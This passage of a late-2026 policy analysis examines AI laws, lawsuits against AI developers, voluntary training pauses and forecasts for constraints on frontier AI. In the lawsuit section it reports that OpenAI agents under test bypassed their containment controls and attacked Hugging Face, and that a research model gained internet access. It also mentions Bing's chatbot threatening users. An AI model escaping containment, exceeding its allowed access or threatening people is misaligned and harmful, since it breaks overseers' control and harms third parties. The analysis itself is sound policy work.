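| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Risk controls and human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
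| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with faster reporting | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The duties now in force take up developers' staff time and make them disclose some information they would otherwise keep secret, but none has visibly forced a large developer to withdraw a profitable model or stop training one. The laws could still have more effect later, because a developer that has published a safety framework can be held to it, and incident reports may give officials the evidence they need for stricter rules.

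#### Attempts to override the states

The technology industry and its allies in Washington have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add similar language to a defence bill failed that December.

President Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law. Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) that Congress had still not regulated AI by November 2026, though that may change now that Democrats have won control.

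### Lawsuits

#### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for using their books to train its Claude models without permission. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training on the books was lawful "fair use". But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books for a permanent library, and the judge said a jury should decide what it owed for those.

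Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so a verdict could in theory have reached about $72 billion. As in the Illinois case over Facebook's face recognition, potential damages that grew with the number of victims led to a large settlement, this time in about a year.

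The settlement made piracy expensive, but Anthropic could keep the models it had already built. Anthropic had begun buying and scanning printed books before the authors sued. It could also afford to pay, since it had announced three days before the settlement that it had raised $13 billion from investors. The case fits the definition of a formal order because the settlement binds Anthropic to delete the pirated files, but the profitable practice of training on books continues with lawfully obtained copies.

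#### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and they had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on 30 September, and sued on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. OpenAI allegedly told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

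The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was working on the problem, which it said "every major AI lab" faced. Even if true, this reply doesn't address the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own record.

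Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations, return money or profits it gained from them, and end what he calls a public nuisance. The suit relies partly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which was also the basis for the order that made Apple allow payment links.

The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every person misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, though, a court order about how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalty.

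#### The suit to halt frontier development

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a much broader case in the same court, San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX division that now makes Grok. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson.

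The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. They allege that five practices are unlawful, including developing superintelligence and AI systems that improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own executives, who have warned that their technology could cause a catastrophe. The nonprofits argue that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

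Those warnings are awkward for the defendants, but an executive who calls a technology dangerous has not admitted that developing it is illegal. Unlike the attorney general, a private party can sue under this law only if it has lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits may meet this requirement, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation may qualify if it diverted staff time and other resources to respond to the practice.

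The nonprofits would then have to persuade a single state judge to halt the main business of several of the world's most valuable companies. Such an order would be extraordinary, since American judges refused to make Google sell its browser or its ad exchange even after finding that it had broken the law. As of the day after they sued, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on the claims.

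Both California cases were less than a month old on 5 December, too new to count as successes or failures.

### The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic

The most aggressive official action against an AI developer was an attempt to remove limits on military use of its model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems.

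Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had used two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

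This doesn't belong in a count of reversals because it was not a regulatory order to end a business practice. But it shows that a government can use its power as a customer much faster than it can pass a law or win an antitrust case. The Pentagon penalized Anthropic first, and the company had to go to court to remove the penalty. A future government could use similar pressure to demand more caution from developers, but only from those that want its business.

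### Pauses the companies chose

In 2026 two developers, one of them OpenAI, briefly stopped work that was central to their business, although no authority had ordered them to. On 18 August, about a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes a second, broader pause. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

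OpenAI resumed after tightening its controls. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and says a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would wait at least six weeks, until January, before it starts pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The company is continuing smaller-scale research. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

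OpenAI's decision was less voluntary than Anthropic's. OpenAI was responding to its own failures, and California began investigating it in the same month as the second pause. Anthropic's delay came 18 days after the nonprofits sued the company, but there is no public evidence that the suit caused it.

None of these pauses is a regulatory reversal, because the companies chose what to stop and when to restart, and nothing would have prevented them from restarting early. OpenAI resumed training within two weeks.

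The pauses are still evidence about whether a halt is feasible. A developer might tell a court that it cannot halt a large training run without ruining its business, much as Google argued that a break-up would damage its products. OpenAI would now find it harder to make that claim about a short halt, because it stopped its most advanced work for 11 days and remained a leading developer.

A longer pause would be a much harder test, because competitors can catch up when only one company stops, and investors who tolerate six weeks may not tolerate a year. Anthropic's delay may also have little effect on the overall pace of AI development. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

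## Whether the record carries over to late constraints on AI developers

Making a dominant technology firm give up an entrenched practice is slow and often fails, while AI developers release more capable models every few months. This contrast supports a pessimistic argument about late constraints:

1. Reversing an entrenched practice usually takes years.
2. AI capabilities change substantially within months.
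3. Governments will not seek a strict limit until the harm is plain.
4. By then, a limit would come too late to prevent the worst of it.

Good evidence supports the claims about speed. The assumptions that governments will wait and that nobody can repair the damage afterwards are easier to dispute.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, the British historian of science David Collingridge argued that while a technology is new, a society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then the technology is entrenched, because people and firms have built their plans around it.

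*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He advised keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to fix. He distrusted projects with long lead times, huge units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle.

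Frontier AI training does badly on most of those tests because it depends on enormous data centres full of specialised chips. That dependence also makes it easy to find, whereas training by many small firms on ordinary hardware would be more flexible in Collingridge's sense but far harder to police.

Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with about four decades of environmental and safety regulation. Regulators usually started late and then caught up. For example, millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began cleaning them up. Control was easier when the harm came from familiar pollutants, or when a few competent organisations ran all the risky facilities, as with nuclear plants and airlines. It was harder for diffuse, loosely defined technologies, and Parson lists AI among them.

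A handful of firms now train the most capable AI models, but millions of people and businesses use them in ways no agency could monitor. Parson's more hopeful cases therefore apply better to limits on training than to limits on use.

Parson adds that catching up counts as success only if nothing collapses or changes irreversibly in the meantime.

### How long an order would take

An estimated 27% of official challenges to technology practices led to real change within five years. Firms were far less likely to give up practices that directly earned them a lot of money.

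This split suggests a reply to the pessimist. A ban on training a future model takes away profit the developer hopes to make, not profit it already earns, and no customer depends on the model yet. Biologists accepted a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s and resumed them under tighter laboratory rules after experts assessed the risks. However, Parson attributes much of the control over such research to public funding, whereas private investors pay for frontier AI.

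Expected profits can also become entrenched. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Collingridge described a similar pattern in energy, where suppliers built capacity in case demand grew, and the new capacity then encouraged that demand. A developer that has promised to pay for this much computing needs better models to earn the money back, so it would probably fight a ban on its next model almost as hard as a ban on its current one.

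An order can also work within weeks when an authority can cut off access to a market, as Italy did with ChatGPT. It is therefore fair to expect a contested order against a developer's main source of income to take years, but an order backed by control over something the developer needs, such as chips, should work faster.

### How fast the target moves

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Half of the 30 challenges had produced a formal order within 3.6 years. Over that period, the lower rate would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of about 50, and the higher rate by a factor of more than two million. The higher rate can't be relied on to continue for that long, but even the lower one would ruin a rule based on a fixed amount of computing power.

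California came close to making a similar mistake with the $100 million threshold in its vetoed bill, SB 1047. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its R1 system. That figure leaves out research and failed experiments, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the threshold would still have become outdated quickly. Winter and Bullock recommend letting an agency define which models a law covers, because it can update the definition much faster than a legislature can.

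Rapid progress is a smaller problem for a law that imposes a continuing duty. For example, a law that requires outside testing of every frontier model would apply to next year's models without amendment, provided that the testers could keep up.

### Whether governments will wait

Legislators have already acted before any catastrophe. California, New York and now Illinois have laws on frontier AI developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

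Proposals in Congress became much stricter during 2026. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. A September draft would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious bills that would create a new regulator with the power to block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

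Public opinion helps explain the change. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least one developer has also asked for rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company wants mandatory testing, independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment.

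The pessimist is still partly right, because some visible harm preceded the stricter drafts, which came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The harm was limited, which makes it the most useful kind of warning if legislators act on it. But passing a federal law is much harder than drafting one. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, according to Winter and Bullock.

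### When late becomes too late

When a judge finally banned Apple's 27% fee, app developers began keeping the money, but a late order against an AI developer might have nothing comparable to restore.

Barnett asks what could stop governments from restraining AI if they later decided to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting frontier development. He wants governments to be able to use a plan that would ban training above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and let rival states inspect one another.

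He identifies 15 developments that would undermine this plan and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and only four reversible. They include:

| Development | How it weakens control | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips spread widely | Inspectors can't find enough of them | Difficult |
| Distributed training | Developers can combine small, unmonitored sites | Difficult |
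| Better algorithms | Dangerous training fits below the legal threshold | Almost impossible |
| A dangerous model exists | Inspectors can't verify that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| A dangerous model's weights are public | Anyone with a few chips can run it | Almost impossible |
| Society depends on AI | Voters and businesses oppose restraint | Difficult |
| States refuse inspection | Rivals can't trust each other to comply | Reversible |

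The difference between training and running a model explains much of the table. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. For the leading open models, the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) fit in about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. A government can therefore watch for training much more easily than it can recall a trained model.

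Automated research could make this worse. Officials might monitor or interview the fairly small group of people who can advance frontier AI, but that would achieve little if AI systems could do the research themselves. Barnett would therefore restrict a model that could automate AI research even if it posed no direct danger.

Governments still have considerable leverage because a few factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Barnett agrees that this makes control feasible today, but he worries that nobody can tell in advance when it will stop being feasible. Researchers don't know how many untracked chips would be too many, and they don't know before a model is trained what it will be able to do.

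Open models make the problem more urgent. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. An order that covered only American companies might therefore delay a dangerous capability by little more than three months. Followers learn from the leaders, so they might take longer to catch up if the leaders stopped, but no government could recall weights that people had already downloaded.

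A lasting limit on training would therefore need agreement between at least the United States and China. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. However, inspectors can count missiles more easily than copies of a model file.

Barnett says his measures matter less for rules based on liability or company reporting, which accept a lower level of assurance. His argument against delay is strong for limits on training but much weaker for audit requirements or the removal of a harmful feature.

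### Other reference classes

Cases about app fees and search defaults may be the wrong comparison for a technology that could transform the economy or kill people. Two other groups of cases give quite different impressions.

AI Impacts, a research group, has studied technologies that people held back despite strong incentives to use them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of them:

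- Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments.
- Some countries have banned or obstructed nuclear power, at an annual cost of up to tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives. Safety regulation made American plants about ten times more expensive to build.
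- Researchers could have infected volunteers to test covid vaccines sooner. Ethical rules delayed the first such trial until after regulators had approved several vaccines.

Much of the restraint in these cases came from social norms, usually backed by regulators. A company that built an illegal reactor would be fined and lose its reputation. Regulators also had reason to be strict, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely thank them for approving something good. Restricting use also slowed development, since nuclear engineers with fewer plants to build had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper.

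These cases show that restraint is possible, but not how often it happens, because AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* deliberately searched for technologies that people had resisted. The list of further candidates in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, which includes chemicals that damage the ozone layer and fracking in some countries, has the same bias.

The group's main doubt about its own cases is that it isn't clear who could have captured the value. Much of the benefit of nuclear power, for example, is cleaner air for everyone, whereas AI companies expect to capture a great deal of value. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, partial success like that of nuclear regulation would not be enough.

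Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, are more pessimistic about regulation. They think it is unlikely to stop AI from causing explosive growth, which they define as world output at least 30% above its previous annual peak. Their reasons are that the potential gains are enormous, that AI could bring a decisive military advantage, and that enforcement would need more and more surveillance as training gets cheaper. They expect AI control to resemble nuclear arms control, which has had real but incomplete effects, more than the regulation of nuclear energy.

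They concede that few past technologies offered gains on this scale. Their closest example is England's attempt from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial machinery secret by banning machine exports and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated the bans, and England repealed them. But England was using the same machines at home as fast as it could, so its failure is good evidence about controlling the spread of chips and model weights but poor evidence about whether a government can restrain firms in its own territory.

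A forecaster would expect something different from each class:

| Reference class | Expectation for a late constraint on AI |
|---|---|
| Challenges to technology practices | It takes years, and usually fails against a firm's main income |
| Environmental and safety regulation | It catches up eventually, if the harm is gradual and repairable |
| Technologies held back | It can last for decades where norms are strong |
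| Industrial technologies with huge gains | It causes delay and leakage, without a lasting block |

These expectations conflict less than they seem to. Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether regulation could hold back growth for decades, and the answer would not change much even if every AI developer submitted to strict outside testing. The record of technology practices is the best guide to how firms would respond to an order to allow such testing. For a limit on training, arms control and past cases of technologies being held back are more relevant, because rivalry between states and fear of disaster would matter more than legal tactics.

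### A forecast for three constraints

The probabilities below are this reference's own estimates as of 5 December 2026. Each is the probability that a constraint produces real change by the end of 2031.

- **Outside testing before release.** A US statute or formal federal rule requires independent experts to test each of the most capable models before its release. Real change means that testers get enough access to find serious problems, and that developers delay models that fail.
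- **Withdrawal of a deployed feature.** A court or regulator in the US, EU or UK orders a leading developer to withdraw an AI feature that has been available for at least a year. The estimate concerns the first such order. Real change means that the feature disappears there and nothing similar replaces it.
- **A binding limit on training.** A law or treaty bars leading American developers from training models above a set level of computing power or capability. Real change means that they stay below it in the territory it covers.

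Each probability in the table assumes that the constraint has passed the previous step, so the overall chance is the product of the three. The delays are counted from the first bill or complaint and apply only if the constraint succeeds. They are shorter than most in the historical record because the 2031 deadline excludes slower successes.

| Constraint | Adoption | Survives challenge | Real change | Overall | Years to order | Years to real change |
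|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 2 | 4 |
| Feature withdrawal | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 2 | 3 |
| Training limit | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 3 | 4 |

#### Outside testing

Outside testing has nearly begun, which is the best evidence that it will become mandatory. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. They also say that one of the three bills, the MONITOR Act, would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach by requiring approval before a release. A president can drop a policy as easily as he adopted it, so only a statute or formal rule counts towards the estimate.

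Multiplying the chance that the constraint survives challenge by the chance that it produces real change gives 0.40, close to the mean of 0.41 for formal orders in the historical record. Testing costs developers little compared with their income, which is a reason to estimate higher. But a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can limit what the auditor sees, so the test could become a formality.

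#### Feature withdrawal

At least one withdrawal order by 2031 is likely, because authorities in three places could issue one and developers offer dozens of features. Whether the order works will depend on how much the feature earns. The last two inputs multiply to 0.48, which is between the historical rates of 0.61 for practices that brought in little money directly and 0.13 for those that brought in a lot. It is closer to 0.61 because most features are a small part of a developer's business.

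#### The training limit

In April 2026 Winter and Bullock saw no realistic chance that a treaty against frontier development or a moratorium on data centre construction would soon become law. Local politics has since moved faster than they expected. In November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures CNBC counted. But opponents mostly cited utility bills, water use and pollution, and those concerns are very different from wanting a national limit on training.

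The estimate of 0.15 for adoption is based on an assumed 25% chance of an incident serious enough to change national politics by 2031, a 45% chance of a limit if that happens, and a 5% chance of a limit if there is no such incident: 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.15. Three-quarters of the total comes from limits that follow a serious incident, which is the situation the pessimistic argument describes.

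Developers are more likely to comply with a limit than one would expect given the money at stake, because large training runs are hard to hide and a government that had imposed a limit would presumably enforce it. However, a limit would count as a reversal even if developers moved their training abroad, so the chance of a limit that makes the world safer is lower than 6%.

#### Which input matters most

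The next table varies one input at a time across a plausible range, shown in brackets, and gives the resulting overall chance.

| Constraint | Varying adoption | Varying survival | Varying real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 18–34% (0.45–0.85) | 21–29% (0.65–0.90) | 13–39% (0.25–0.75) |
| Feature withdrawal | 34–46% (0.70–0.95) | 33–46% (0.65–0.90) | 24–54% (0.35–0.80) |
| Training limit | 2–15% (0.05–0.35) | 5–8% (0.50–0.85) | 4–8% (0.35–0.80) |

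The estimates for outside testing and feature withdrawal depend mostly on whether developers would comply in substance, so a forecaster should look closely at who chooses the testers, what the testers can see and whether a bad result delays a release. The estimate for a training limit depends far more on whether the limit would be adopted than on anything else. All three estimates would rise after a serious incident.

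### Acting early, building capacity or waiting

Barnett concludes that governments should act before they are sure they need to. He wants them to track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, make developers report their models' capabilities, and start talks between the United States and China. These measures would keep a halt to AI development possible without imposing one, and he considers their drawbacks relatively small.

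Some of his measures have a drawback that he doesn't dwell on. He suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. That would make chips easier to find, but it would also strengthen some of the firms whose dominance competition authorities have spent years trying to reduce.

Winter and Bullock would avoid strict rules for now and spend almost without limit on the government's ability to write good ones later. They propose reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, better security for model weights, government testing and much more hiring of technical experts. They are sceptical of early regulation because governments predict technology badly. Congress regulated digital home taping in 1992, for example, and personal computers soon made the law mostly obsolete.

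They argue for starting now because expertise takes years to build. Europe's experience supports this, since the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI while the technical standards were still unfinished. The measures can also be very light. By their account, an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

One objection is that a government with more power over AI might misuse it. For this reason, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals, and they cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning. A harder problem for their strategy is that officials could spend five years becoming competent, and by then the chips and weights could have spread beyond their reach. Better security for weights would help, but not with models that developers publish deliberately.

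Some policymakers and researchers want stronger evidence of harm before governments commit themselves. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, he said that AI rules must be based on empirical evidence, and 17 researchers argued in 2024 that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. This position has merit because a bad rule can be as hard to remove as a bad technology.

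Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that AI companies control much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. That history doesn't show that today's sceptics are insincere, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating them as a single camp.

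Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with its AI, from process rules, which govern how the developer works, for example by making it register models or report incidents. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 process measures. As of February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government AI safety institute.

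Someone who wants to wait for evidence could accept most of those 15 measures, and so could Barnett or Winter and Bullock. The remaining disagreement is mostly about chips and training, where gathering information may not be enough to keep a limit possible. Barnett's measures prepare for the possibility that a limit will be needed. If the chance that the United States adopts a training limit by 2031 is around 15%, those measures are worth adopting only if they impose little burden or if the harm a limit could prevent is very large.
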